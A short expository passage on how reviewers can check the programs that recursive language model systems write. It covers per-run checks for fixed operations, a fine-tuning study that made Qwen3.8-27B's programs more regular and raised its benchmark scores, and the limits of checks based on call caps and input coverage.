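A reviewer has to find the relevant line. *State Representation and Termination for Recursive Reasoning Systems* (2026) describes the RLM's stored state as an unstructured buffer. The next run may use different variables, a different loop or no loop, so they can't write a test for the loop beforehand. With a fixed operation, code can check on every run that each item was passed in once and that a valid answer came back.

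Training can make the programs more regular. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab had Claude Opus 5.5 propose a suitable program for each of their eight benchmarks, then trained Qwen3.8-27B on runs that followed those programs. Its average score rose from 46.1 to 58.5. The share of runs with at least one recursive call rose from 43% to 97%, and the share that reached the 40-turn limit fell from 33% to 1%. A reviewer could prepare for the programs the trained model usually writes, but it can still write others.

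Some checks work for any program, such as capping the number of calls or comparing the final answer with the stored result. The share of the input that the subqueries covered is harder to use as a check. Low coverage would be a warning sign on a counting question, but the festival run answered correctly after sending only one of 1,000 articles to GPT-5-mini.
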